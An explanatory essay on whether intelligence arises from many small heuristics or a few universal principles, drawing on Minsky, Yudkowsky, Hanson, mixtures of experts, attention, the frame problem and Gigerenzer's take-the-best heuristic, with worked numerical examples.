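# Is Intelligence Many Small Rules or a Few Universal Principles?

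## What do the two views claim?

Intelligence is, roughly, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *What is Intelligence?* (2013), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, takes this definition from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who found that most definitions converge on it. The definition leaves open what produces the ability. Some researchers think it comes from a very large number of small rules, each good in some situations and useless in others. Others think that a few general procedures produce most of it, and that what look like many separate tricks are those procedures applied to different cases.

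In the opening chapter of *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, describes carrying a cup of tea across a room while talking to friends. He splits this skill into processes for grasping, balancing, moving and thirst, and the balancing process works independently of the grasping one. He estimates that at least a hundred processes shape the wrist, palm and hand, and that another thousand muscle systems keep the body walking. If you stumble, other processes take over, some to place your feet and some to deal with the hot tea.

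The same walk can also be described in one sentence: predict where the tea is about to go, compare that with where you want it, and make the movement that shrinks the difference. This works for a full or half-empty cup, on stairs or on a moving train, and for steering a bicycle. Both descriptions could be true of the same person, though the short one omits how anybody predicts the tea's movement, and the list of processes doesn't explain why they all serve the same goal.

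### Many small rules

Minsky calls his small processes agents. Each does something simple that needs no thought, and intelligence appears when they join into societies. In a section called *The World of Blocks*, he replaces any agent that has to do something complicated with a group of simpler ones. Otherwise, the theory would resemble the nineteenth-century chess-playing machine with a person hidden inside.

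Part of his motive was practical. Early AI programs played chess, proved theorems or recognised printed characters, but none could do another's job. Minsky recalls in Edge's *Smart Machines* that nobody had a good idea of how to combine them, and that he wrote the book to solve this problem. His answer, in the section *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, is that "the trick is that there is no trick". People have many imperfect methods, switch when one fails, and remember how each one fails. Minsky argues that the power of intelligence comes from this diversity. In an interview he makes the same point about survival, saying that animals have no survival instinct as such, only a collection of mechanisms that help in different situations.

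A rule, or heuristic, is a simple condition and response that is useful in some situations but may be wrong in others. It is based on a micro-correlation, a weak regularity that links a cue to an outcome, such as steam over a cup to tea too hot to drink. A bag of heuristics is a set of many separate rules whose contributions add up to an answer, with no single procedure behind them.

The blogger Sodium applied the idea to neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, in *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* (2024). Sodium defines a heuristic as a local, interpretable and simple function that a network learns from its training data. It might be a logical test, an arithmetic operation or a lookup, such as one that links the Eiffel Tower to Paris. Sodium claims that a bag of heuristics is a useful model of what networks compute, and that networks handle new cases by combining heuristics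 in ways that don't appear in the training data. Sodium also claims, with less confidence, that learning more heuristics and more ways to combine them is enough to reach and surpass human-level AI.

This position is stronger than it may look, because it allows that networks can search and plan, and claims that heuristics carry out both. It also allows the bag of heuristics to be large. Sodium guesses that explaining a single answer might take between a thousand and a million heuristics, though allowing so many invites the objection that no test could refute the view.

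### A few universal principles

A universal principle is a briefly stated procedure or law that applies unchanged across situations. The best-known argument that something like this is central to intelligence comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. His *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008) describes optimisation as steering the world toward outcomes that rank high among one's preferences. It defines intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used, and requires that the optimisation work across domains. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person can watch both and then build a dam with a honeycomb structure.

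This definition describes what an intelligence achieves, not how it works, so a large enough collection of rules could satisfy it. Concluding that intelligence rests on a few principles requires a further argument. A commenter on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014) argues that people became chemical engineers and programmers long before evolution could have produced specialised equipment for either job, so they must have used abilities they already had. Yudkowsky's own version is that humans can design cars even though they have a visual cortex but no car-design cortex.

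The defensible version of the universal-principles view is that in worlds like this one, which run on fairly simple laws, a procedure that exploits lawfulness in general should work almost anywhere. Yudkowsky doesn't think any mind could do well in every conceivable universe, since most conceivable universes are noise, with nothing to learn.

### Compact, ensemble and adaptable intelligence

Another blogger, DragonGod, tried to define the contrast more exactly in *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* (2022). General intelligence is compact if some optimising procedure that doesn't break down into narrower ones works efficiently across real-world problems. The definition requires efficiency because random search eventually solves any problem with finitely many candidate answers. General intelligence is an ensemble if efficient general performance comes only from combining many narrow optimisers.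 An ensemble also needs a gate, which sets how much weight each narrow optimiser gets in a given situation.

DragonGod leans toward the view that intelligence is an ensemble of many small rules, mostly because of the human brain. Six-month-old babies tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. This narrowing would be odd if people had a fully general procedure even for faces. The essay also gives evidence for the other view. In people born blind, the visual cortex takes on other work, such as reading braille, which looks like one flexible learner adapting to whatever input it gets.

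A commenter objected that the two options leave out a third. A mind might apply one process to every task without internal change, or it might have a fixed set of specialised processes and be unable to handle tasks outside them. The third kind, which the commenter calls "universally adaptable", needs specialised processes but can develop new ones as tasks arise. The commenter treats the difference between this kind and the fixed set as a matter of degree, with humans somewhere in between. DragonGod replied that "ensemble" had mostly meant this all along, since the world contains too many kinds of problem for a fixed set to be practical. A commenter on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* had suggested much the same thing years earlier, calling it a "skill acquisition module".

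The adaptable option narrows the dispute because it combines one general procedure for making skills with many particular skills. The commenter and DragonGod still disagree about transfer. The commenter expects a better procedure for making skills to help in every domain, while DragonGod expects it to speed up learning in new domains without changing accuracy in old ones. The commenter points out that transfer would be somewhat limited even for a compact intelligence, because much of what anyone learns in getting good at chess concerns particular arrangements of chess pieces and is no use for Go.

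### Three questions that people run together

"Many rules or few principles?" sounds like a single question, but it contains at least three, and the answers can come apart.

One question is how many rules there really are. A multiplication table up to nine times nine has 81 entries, all of which follow from a one-line definition of multiplication. A telephone directory with 81 entries can't be shortened this way. Description length, the size of the shortest complete statement of a rule set, is small for the table and large for the directory. But a short description doesn't make a system compact in DragonGod's sense. DragonGod counts AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, as non-compact even though its definition is brief. AIXI builds on Solomonoff induction, which weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity.

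Rules also differ in scope, the range of situations in which a person or machine uses them. "Don't open with the rook's pawn" applies only to chess, while an equally short rule, finding the last digit of a sum from the last digits of the numbers, works for all whole numbers. Sodium's definition includes any simple arithmetic operation, so a bag of heuristics in that sense could contain rules of very wide scope.

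The remaining question is whether a simple learning process produced the rules. A simple learner can end up with a huge collection of local rules. One such learner stores each example with its right answer, then gives any new case the answer of the most similar stored example. One sentence is enough to specify this learner, but after a million examples it holds a million rules, each applying only to cases similar to its example. All the complexity comes from the examples, and if they share no pattern, no short statement can reproduce what the learner has learned.

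In *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior*, Hillis (1988) describes a less artificial case, a simulation of evolution that bred programs for sorting numbers. Each simulated individual carried a pattern of comparisons and exchanges. Accurate and efficient sorters were more likely to survive, and the survivors combined their patterns, with occasional random changes. After tens of thousands of generations, the population sorted very efficiently, but Hillis did not understand in detail how the resulting programs worked, even though he had written the simulation. Because sorting is a general skill, this example bears mostly on how complicated the product of a simple process can get, and much less on scope. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025) studied a case closer to the present dispute in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They looked inside language models doing basic arithmetic and found a sparse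 set of important neurons, each of which detects a numerical pattern and outputs matching answers. One short training procedure had produced all of these neurons.

So a simple learner is no evidence against many rules. Nor does a long list of rules show that nothing simple lies behind it.

### What people have thought hangs on the answer

In AI the dispute has mattered mainly for forecasts. From 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on whether a single AI might improve itself so fast that it left everything else far behind within weeks or even hours. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a review of the debate's predictions, reports both men's estimates. Yudkowsky thought about ten insights were still missing, with perhaps only one or two important ones. Hanson thought that big insights are rare and that most useful tools need thousands of small ones, which a large community of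 builders and users accumulates. If Yudkowsky was right, one small team might find the missing insights and get far ahead of everyone else. In Hanson's view, improvement spreads through the whole economy, and nobody gets very far ahead alone.

Later events have partly supported each view. Hanson saw promise in Cyc, a project to write down common knowledge by hand that now has some 25 million axioms, and the reviewer judges that Yudkowsky was plainly right to dismiss it. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without any human games, which Yudkowsky took as evidence that the right architecture can skip centuries of accumulated know-how. Hanson answered that his view had always allowed for narrow tools that could do this. But Yudkowsky had expected algorithms to matter far more than computing power, and the following decade of progress relied on computing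 power. Language models also learn from a large share of everything people have written, which fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated content.

The reviewer finds that who was right about few insights versus many depends on how the question is read. If the question is how much small engineering work goes into progress, Hanson was closer. If it is whether a simple architecture can do many different things, Yudkowsky was, although the reviewer searched the debate and could not find him clearly predicting this. This is the same confusion as in the previous section. Knowing that a learner has a simple architecture doesn't tell us how many rules it learns, or how many people's small improvements were needed to make it work.

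DragonGod also argued that if intelligence is an ensemble, investment in smarter machines may stop paying before they get far beyond humans. In some domains, each further gain in predictive accuracy is worth exponentially less than the one before, and getting better in one domain does too little for the others to offset the decline. With a compact intelligence, one improvement would help in every domain. DragonGod admits several weaknesses in the argument. The exponential decline applies where people use predictions like betting odds, as in selling insurance, but a slight edge can be worth a great deal in a contest where the winner takes most of the prize. Prediction is also only one part of intelligence. Commenters added that an AI running in parallel could perhaps learn all the domains. They also argued that the value of a bet depends on how good the other bettors are, so returns might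 rise steeply until a machine matched them and flatten only afterwards.

### How a neural network works, and how researchers look inside one

Much of the newer evidence comes from neural networks, so it helps to know what goes on in them. A network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and applies a cut-off. In a common version with two inputs:

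output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

Suppose x₁ is 1 when a picture shows a dog's ears and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is 1 when it shows a dog's snout and 0 otherwise. If both weights are 3 and the constant b is −4, the neuron outputs 2 when the picture shows both ears and snout, and 0 otherwise. If the next step multiplies that 2 by 2.5, the neuron adds 5 to the network's score for "dog". Sodium gives nearly the same example of a heuristic.

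A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a series of layers. Attention layers move information from one token's list to another's. MLP layers consist of neurons like the one above and work on each token's list separately. Each layer adds its result to a running total, called the residual stream, which later layers use as input. In another of Sodium's examples, an MLP layer processing "Michael Jordan" might add "professional basketball player" to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the total into a probability for each possible next token.

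Nobody writes the weights by hand. They start out random, and the training program compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next. The error gives a number, the loss L. Calculus shows how L would change if each weight moved slightly, and the program shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. The program repeats this one-line update over a vast amount of text, and in doing so can set billions of weights.

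Researchers describe what a trained network is doing in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a pattern of activity that represents some property of the input or of the planned output, such as "dog ears" or "this text is French". It may spread over many neurons, and one neuron can be part of several features. A circuit is the subset of the network's parts that carries out a given task.

The crudest way to find out what a part does is ablation, which means switching it off, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average value, and seeing what gets worse. Brain damage is a natural version of this. DragonGod describes people who, after injury to one region of the visual cortex, can no longer tell faces apart but can still mostly tell objects apart, and a much rarer condition with the reverse pattern. The two conditions together suggest that the brain has separate machinery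 for faces and objects. Hillis warns that injuries seldom remove exactly one area, and that one capacity may make up for the loss of another. In a network, researchers can switch off exactly the part they choose, but networks often contain backups, so a network can do fine without a part that matters when it runs normally.

Activation patching is more specific. Researchers run the model on two inputs, say "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of", and record its internal activity. Then they rerun the Colosseum sentence with one piece of activity copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that piece carries information about the landmark that the model uses to answer. If nothing changes, the information may be elsewhere or in several places.

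A linear probe reads a network's activity without changing it. Researchers record the activity h in some layer for many inputs, label each input for a property of interest, and fit a weighted sum, w·h + b, that predicts the label. If the probe does well on new inputs, the layer contains the property in a form that is easy to read. The network may still not use it, so after a probe succeeds, careful researchers change the activity and check whether the output changes too.

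## How can many weak rules give one answer, and what picks the relevant ones?

Suppose you want to know from across the street whether a café is open. The lights are on, and there is a bicycle by the door and a menu board on the pavement. Cleaners also turn on lights, and anyone can leave a bicycle there, so no single cue is conclusive, but together they suggest the café is probably open. On the many-rules view, most intelligent behaviour comes from combining weak evidence in this way. Each rule adds a little support for some answers, a gate scales each rule's contribution to suit the situation, and the system chooses the answer with the most support.

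As a formula:

score(y, x) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) · wᵢ(y)

Here x is the situation, y is a possible answer such as "open" or "closed", and i numbers the rules. The weight wᵢ(y) is how strongly rule i supports answer y, and it is negative if the rule counts against y. The gate's output gᵢ(x) is how much rule i should count in situation x. It is 1 when the rule counts in full and 0 when its cue is missing or irrelevant. Σ means you add up the results for all the rules. You do this for each possible answer and pick the one with the highest score.

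### A worked example in odds

The weights can come from likelihood ratios. A cue's likelihood ratio is how many times more often the cue appears when an answer is true than when it is false. If 90% of open cafés have their lights on, and 30% of closed ones do, the ratio for lights is 3. Say that the ratio for the bicycle is 2 and the ratio for the menu board is 4. Suppose also that the cues are independent, which means that among open cafés the lights tell you nothing about the bicycle or the board, and likewise among closed ones. Starting from even odds, you multiply:

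1 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 24

The odds that the café is open are now 24 to 1, a probability of 24/25, or 96%. Logarithms turn this multiplication into the sum in the formula. The natural logarithms of 3, 2 and 4 are about 1.10, 0.69 and 1.39, which add up to 3.18, the logarithm of 24. So each cue's weight for "open" is the logarithm of its ratio, and its weight for "closed" can be 0.

Now suppose a street festival is on, and all the cafés leave their menu boards out overnight. The board was the strongest of the three cues, but it no longer provides any evidence, so its gate should be 0. The odds fall to 3 × 2 = 6 to 1, or a probability of 86%.

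Even much weaker cues can add up. A cue with a ratio of 1.2 moves even odds only to about 55%, but twenty independent cues of that strength move them to about 38 to 1, or 97%. This is a large part of the many-rules view's appeal, because weak regularities are easy to find.

Independent cues are harder to find. Suppose you notice a second lit window, also with a ratio of 3, and multiply again to get 72 to 1. If one switch controls both lamps, the second window adds no information, and the correct odds are still 24 to 1. With ten lit windows on that switch, multiplying by 3 for each one would give odds of more than 470,000 to 1. Most real cues are only partly correlated. Suppose that, among cafés whose first window is lit, the second is also lit in 90% of the open ones and 60% of the closed ones. The correct ratio for the second window is then 1.5, and the odds are 36 to 1.

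You can correct for the double counting by giving each of the two lamps half the weight. But if one lamp's bulb burns out, the other lamp should get its full weight back. The right weight for a rule therefore depends on which other rules are in use, so even in a bag of heuristics, the rules can't be completely separate.

### Soft constraints

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky described a design that learns these dependencies. Connectionism models the mind with networks of simple units, and Smolensky treats each connection as a soft constraint. A positive connection from unit a to unit b means that if a is active, b should be too. A hard rule has consequences on its own, but other constraints can override a soft one, so adding a constraint can overturn a conclusion that held before. This design needs no separate gate, because an inactive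 unit contributes nothing.

In one experiment, people described imagined rooms using a list of 40 features, such as a window or a toilet. Smolensky and colleagues used the statistics of these descriptions to set the connections of a network, then turned on its units for "ceiling" and "oven". The network settled into a state that included a coffee cup and a coffee pot but no fireplace or computer, although no unit stood for "kitchen". It had moved step by step toward the combination of features that best fitted all the constraints set by its connections. Smolensky calls this fit harmony.

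Smolensky points out that the correct strength of a connection usually depends on all the other connections, not just on how strongly its two units are correlated. This is the same problem as the two lamps. Learning procedures solve it by making many small local adjustments.

Another of Smolensky's networks answers questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when a resistance increases. No single part contains Ohm's law, which relates current, voltage and resistance. Instead, many units each encode one combination of changes that the law allows. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, the network always finds the correct answer, as if it contained the law. If the information it receives is contradictory, it satisfies as many constraints as it can, even if that means violating Ohm's law. The researchers put this knowledge in by hand, so the network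 isn't evidence that a network would learn it. But it shows that a universal law can correctly describe what a system does even when the system contains only small, local constraints. Smolensky thought the mind's unity lay at a lower level, in a few principles that govern all the units and connections.

### Mixtures of experts

Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues gave the gate a network of its own in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991). Several small networks, the experts, all receive the same input. A gating network also receives it, computes a number sⱼ for each expert j, and turns these numbers into shares:

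gⱼ(x) = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

The exponential makes every share positive, and dividing by the total makes the shares add up to 1. If the numbers for three experts are 2, 1 and 0, their shares are about 67%, 24% and 9%.

Earlier versions of this design trained the experts on the error of their blended output. Suppose the right answer is 10, one expert outputs 6, the other outputs 14, and each has a share of one half. The blend is right, so training changes neither expert, although both are wrong. Each expert learns to cancel the errors that the others leave, so the system tends to use many experts on every case. Jacobs and colleagues instead averaged the experts' separate errors, which gives a squared error of 16 in this example. This trains each expert to produce the whole answer itself. Training also raises the share of any expert that does better than the weighted average on a case, so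 the system tends to end up with one expert per case.

They tested a refined version on four vowels spoken by 75 people, using two sound frequencies as the input. Each expert could only draw one straight line between vowels. After training on 50 of the speakers, mixtures of four or eight experts correctly classified 90% of the vowels from the other 25. Ordinary networks of similar size did equally well but needed about twice as many passes through the training data. In every run, the gate gave all but two or three experts almost no share. On this small task, competition produced a few rules that each covered a good part of the problem.

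The blended version is closer to a bag of heuristics, and the competitive version to a set of specialists. Many current language models contain mixture-of-experts layers whose gates pick a few experts for each token, but we can't infer from the name alone how specialised those experts are.

### Attention

Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, also weigh information by the situation. In an attention layer, each token's list of numbers produces three shorter lists, called a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the query of token i with the key of token j by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results, written qᵢ · kⱼ. It then computes:

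aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here d is the length of each query and key, vⱼ is the value of token j, and m runs over all the tokens that token i can draw on. The share aᵢⱼ acts as the gate. For example, after the text "The keys to the cabinet", the model has to choose between "is" and "are". The choice depends on "keys", even though "cabinet" is closer. If the comparisons for "keys", "cabinet" and "to" are 3, 1 and 0 after dividing by √d, their shares are about 84%, 11% and 4%, ignoring the other words. Most of what moves to the last token then comes from "keys".

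Training fixes the numbers that turn tokens into queries and keys, but the attention shares computed from them differ from text to text. Attention selects sources of information rather than rules as such. Much of the selection among rules happens in the MLP layers, where each neuron's cut-off acts as a small gate.

### What decides which rules are relevant?

In the café example, the gate could ignore the menu board because we assumed that the festival mattered. Outside such examples, something has to work out what matters. You might add a rule to ignore menu boards during festivals, but that rule would have exceptions too. For example, one café might take its board in every night. If every rule needs another rule to determine when it applies, the process never ends. Psychologists who think that people switch between heuristics also have to explain what does the switching.

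Philosophers call this the frame problem, which began as a narrower problem in logic. A program that reasons about actions must be able to infer that painting a box doesn't move it and that moving it doesn't change its colour. Writing out every such fact for 100 actions and 1,000 properties might take nearly 100,000 statements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, researchers have more or less solved this version by using logics with a default rule that things stay the same unless there is evidence that they changed. The broader question of how anyone considers only what is relevant has been much harder to answer.

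In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrates the problem of picking out what is relevant with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. It pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, knowing that the bomb is on the wagon too but not realizing that the bomb will come out with it. The second, R1D1, is built to deduce the consequences of its actions, and its bomb goes off while it is proving that the wagon's wheels will turn more times than there are wheels. The third, R2D1, labels each consequence as relevant or irrelevant, and its bomb goes off while it is still adding to its list of thousands of consequences to ignore.

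Better probabilities wouldn't have saved R1D1. Dennett imagines giving it the exact probability of every effect of its actions, including a 0.997 chance that the bomb stays on the wagon. It would still have to find that one number among all the others in time. Likewise, in the café example, you could know the correct ratio for every cue in every situation and still not think of the festival.

Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, argued that we cannot limit in advance what might turn out to be relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot taking a cup out of a cupboard. The robot can now fill the cup, which matters if its job is to make tea, but if its job is to clean the cupboard, the bare patch of shelf matters instead. Fodor called the difficulty "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus warned of a regress, in which you need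 to know the context to pick the relevant features, but need relevant features to recognise the context.

The universal-principles view also has this problem. Dennett says we can't expect to deduce everything a person knows from a few axioms, because experience keeps teaching us things that don't follow from what we already knew. Even a person with a few excellent principles would still need a way to find the right fact at the right time.

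Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards (2012), in *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science*, argue that this problem arises throughout the study of the mind. Relevance realisation is their name for finding what matters while ignoring nearly everything else. A chess game with 30 legal moves per turn and 60 turns has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible courses, so no player can check them all. Heuristics shorten the search by fixing in advance where to look, but searching few places often misses the answer and searching many takes too long.

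Sometimes the search can't succeed until you look at the problem differently. In one puzzle, you remove two diagonally opposite corner squares from a chessboard and try to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes. Most people start by imagining arrangements, of which there are far too many to check. But each domino covers one black and one white square, and the missing corners are the same colour, so no arrangement can work. The colours are visible from the start, but it is hard to explain why someone suddenly treats them as relevant.

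### Can the gate be learned?

One reply to the regress is that a gate doesn't need rules about rules. The gate in a mixture of experts computes each expert's share from the input in a fixed number of steps. *Hierarchies of adaptive experts* (Jordan and Jacobs, 1991) extended the design to split the possible inputs into regions and then split those regions again, with one training procedure for the whole system. This hierarchy has a finite number of levels, so it also avoids the regress.

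Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, preferred neural networks to programs made of facts and explicit rules for a similar reason. He thought a sense of relevance was a kind of know-how. Beginners at chess follow rules about material and control of the centre, while masters can look at a position and see within seconds that White must attack on the king's side. Dreyfus saw no reason to think masters still use the beginner's rules unconsciously. Smolensky (1987), in *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation*, suggested how one network could both follow rules and learn to answer without them. It stores instructions as patterns of activity and follows them one at a time. Practice builds direct connections from input to output, until the network produces the answer before it can retrieve the first instruction.

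The early experiments made the gate's job fairly easy. In *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, Jacobs and Jordan trained a system to identify either an object on a simulated retina or its location, with nine possibilities for each. The system always gave the easier "where" task to its simplest expert, which was the best allocation, but the gate received a label identifying the task. In another test, the gate received the identity of the load a robot arm was carrying, but not its weight, and the system learned to use different experts for light, medium and heavy loads. Nowlan and Hinton, in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, found that the gate's input strongly influences how the system divides up a task. Researchers who choose that input therefore solve part of the relevance problem themselves.

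In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues take this objection further. They argue that an organism has to turn a vague problem into a well-defined one before it can use rules at all, and that no algorithm does this the way organisms do. Language models make this strong form of the objection hard to maintain. Their attention layers receive the whole text with no label for the task, yet the models can answer loosely worded questions on almost any subject. A model may still rely on a cue that has stopped being informative, if nothing in its training showed that this could happen.

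Anyone who defends the many-rules view with a learned gate concedes that one general procedure trains both the gate and the rules. Defenders of universal principles must also concede that this procedure provides no knowledge of cafés without examples, and that what is learned from those examples may apply only to cafés.

### Can competition replace a judge?

Perhaps nothing needs to judge relevance, because the rules or specialised processes compete and the strongest win. In *Modularity and Relevance* (2005), the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber applies this idea to the whole mind. He thinks the mind consists of a great many modules, specialised mechanisms such as one for recognising faces. At any moment many modules have something to work on, but the brain can't supply them all with energy. A frog can manage with a fixed order of priority, in which escaping a predator comes before catching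 a fly, but people have far too many modules for that.

Sperber suggests that the brain's energy flows to whatever is producing the largest mental effects, such as new conclusions and corrected beliefs, for the least effort. The brain doesn't have to calculate effects or effort to do this. Muscles regulate their effort mostly through local chemistry, and Sperber supposes that rough physical signals in the brain could direct its energy in a similar way. If two trains of thought are equally productive but one is becoming harder work, energy should shift to the other.

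As evidence that modules compete, Sperber cites an experiment in which people watched a video and kept track of basketball passes. About half failed to notice a gorilla that walked through the players and thumped its chest. So the right input isn't enough to make a module finish its work. But the experiment doesn't show that competition picks what is relevant, and a gorilla is arguably worth noticing. The physical signals that would guide the competition are also hypothetical. In *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, Sperber and Wilson (1996) agree that their theory doesn't solve the frame problem as Fodor defined it, though they think people take his definition too seriously.

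Vervaeke and colleagues also do without a central judge. They propose that the brain sets tendencies against each other, much as one part of the nervous system raises arousal while another lowers it. One tendency favours actions that have recently brought rewards, and another discourages going back to the same thing. Together they let an animal switch between using what it has found and exploring, without having "explore" as a goal. The broader opposition is between efficiency and resilience, meaning the spare flexibility that helps when conditions change. Vervaeke compares this to Darwin's theory, which explains how organisms keep becoming fit without listing the features that make them fit, since these differ from place to place. The proposal is a plausible account of how the brain decides when to give up on an approach, but it explains much less well why someone who gives up on arranging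 dominoes then thinks of the colours.

Competition also creates a difficulty for the many-rules view, because it requires a general principle. Processes can compete only if something makes them comparable, such as harmony in Smolensky's networks, log odds in the café example, or effect against effort in Sperber's theory. Each of these is a short principle that applies to every rule but has almost no content. You can't work out from a preference for large effects with little effort that cafés leave their boards out during festivals.

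### Is the gate the universal part?

A defender of universal principles can accept all the local rules and argue that the gate makes the system generally intelligent. Attention, for example, uses the same short equation for a recipe, a legal contract or a proof. It also avoids two of the problems in Dennett's and Fodor's examples. R2D1 fails because it goes through the consequences one by one, while attention compares many tokens in parallel and stops after a fixed number of layers. And any earlier token that the model can still access may affect the next one, so nobody has to decide beforehand which parts of the text could matter. However, standard attention needs about a hundred times as many comparisons for a text ten times as long.

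But the equation alone doesn't find anything relevant, because with random numbers in place of the trained ones, it would pick out words arbitrarily. A large model has billions of trained numbers that produce queries and keys, and these let it connect "are" with "keys". They might encode a few general ways of finding what matters, or a huge number of narrow rules, such as looking for a plural noun before a verb. If they encode narrow rules, the gate would be a second bag of heuristics that share one equation.

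Description length and scope can help tell these possibilities apart. It would favour the universal reading if a short statement could replace most of a gate's trained numbers without making its choices worse. It would also favour that reading if a gate trained on cafés could pick the relevant cues in a faulty electrical circuit without further training. If the gate had to learn each subject separately, most of its knowledge would be as local as the rules it selects.

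## Do people decide with a collection of heuristics?

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that people decide with an "adaptive toolbox", a collection of simple heuristics that each suit some kinds of problem. To support this, he has used questions like "Which city has more inhabitants, Hamburg or Cologne?" Few people outside Germany know the figures, but many know other things about the cities, such as whether they have a top football team. People mostly use the heuristics in a toolbox one at a time, unlike those in a bag of heuristics, so the gate has to pick a single rule.

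### Take-the-best

The best-known tool is take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) set out in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*. To judge which of two cities is larger, you follow these steps:

1. If you recognise only one of the cities, choose it. If you recognise neither, guess.
2. If you recognise both, recall the most valid cue for each city.
3. If one city has the cue and the other doesn't, stop and choose the city that has it.
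4. Otherwise, go on to the next most valid cue. If you run out of cues, guess.

A cue's validity is how often it points to the larger city, among pairs in which only one city has it. For example, when only one of two German cities has a major-league football team, that city is larger 87% of the time. Here are the six most valid cues for Hamburg and Cologne:

| Cue | Validity | Hamburg | Cologne |
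|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 100% | no | no |
| Former exposition site | 91% | yes | yes |
| Major-league football team | 87% | yes | yes |
| On the Intercity rail line | 78% | yes | yes |
| State capital | 77% | yes | no |
| One-letter licence plate | 75% | no | yes |

The fifth cue is the first to separate the cities, so you stop there and choose Hamburg, which is correct. You never consider the licence plate, which favours Cologne. If you had counted all nine cues in the study equally, each city would have scored five, and you would have had to guess. Take-the-best also makes mistakes. It picks Dortmund over Essen because of Dortmund's football team, but Essen was slightly larger.

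Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression, a statistical method that gives each cue the weight that best fits known cases and allows for overlap between cues. They simulated people who knew different amounts about the 83 largest German cities. On average, take-the-best chose correctly in 65.8% of pairs and regression in 65.7%, although take-the-best used only about 6 of the 20 available pieces of information. The validities and regression weights came from the same cities that the simulated people had to judge, so the comparison didn't test either method on new data.

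The simulation also showed that knowing more can make you less accurate. When students in Chicago recognised only one of two German cities, it was the larger one about 80% of the time. If you recognise half the cities and know nothing else about them, you can use recognition in about half the pairs and must guess in the rest, so you will be right 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65% of the time. If you then learn only the names of the other cities, you will have to guess every time and will be right only 50% of the time.

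### Why ignoring information can help

A fairer contest fits each method to some of the cases and tests it on the others. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, review 20 such contests, on questions such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. Regression fitted the known cases best, but on new cases it was less accurate on average than both take-the-best and tallying, which just counts the cues in favour of each option. Take-the-best used 2.4 cues on average, while the other two methods used 7.7. Experienced decision theorists whom Gigerenzer's group had asked to predict the result typically expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

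The usual explanation is a trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is how far a method's estimates are from the truth on average, and variance is how much they change from one sample to another:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Suppose the correct weight for a cue is 0.5. A flexible method gets this right on average, but with small samples its estimates have a variance of 0.16. A rigid method always uses 0.3, so its variance is 0 and its squared bias is 0.04. The rigid method has the smaller error, even though its weight is always wrong. With five times as much data, the flexible method's variance falls to about 0.032, which makes its error smaller than the rigid method's.

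Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, reanalysed one of the 20 data sets, which concerned house prices. They found that take-the-best predicted better than regression after 20 training comparisons but worse after 100. So the success of simple heuristics depends partly on having little experience to learn from. People are often in that situation, but this result doesn't show that a mind should keep ignoring cues once it has plenty of experience.

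### How might a person choose a heuristic?

Someone with several heuristics could compare their costs and benefits before every decision. But choosing a method for this comparison leads back to the regress about gates. Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, propose that people instead learn from reward which strategy to use. Each strategy i has an expectancy q(i), and the probability of using it is its share of the total:

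p(i) = q(i) / Σⱼ q(j)

After using a strategy, you add the payoff to its expectancy. You therefore become more likely to choose strategies with high payoffs, without reasoning about why they work.

*The importance of learning when making inferences* (Rieskamp, 2008) applied the theory to an earlier experiment in which 24 people repeatedly chose between company shares. A correct choice earned 7 pence, and each of six cues cost 1 penny. Anyone who bought all six could keep at most 1 penny, while guessing earned 3.5 pence on average. The fitted model gave people an average starting preference of 59% for weighing all the cues and 41% for take-the-best, although they would have preferred a strategy that needs few cues if they had worked out the costs and benefits beforehand. By the end of the experiment, 11 people seemed to be using take-the-best and 9 seemed to be weighing the evidence. Rieskamp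 warns that researchers can only infer these strategies from behaviour, and that a model without separate strategies might fit better.

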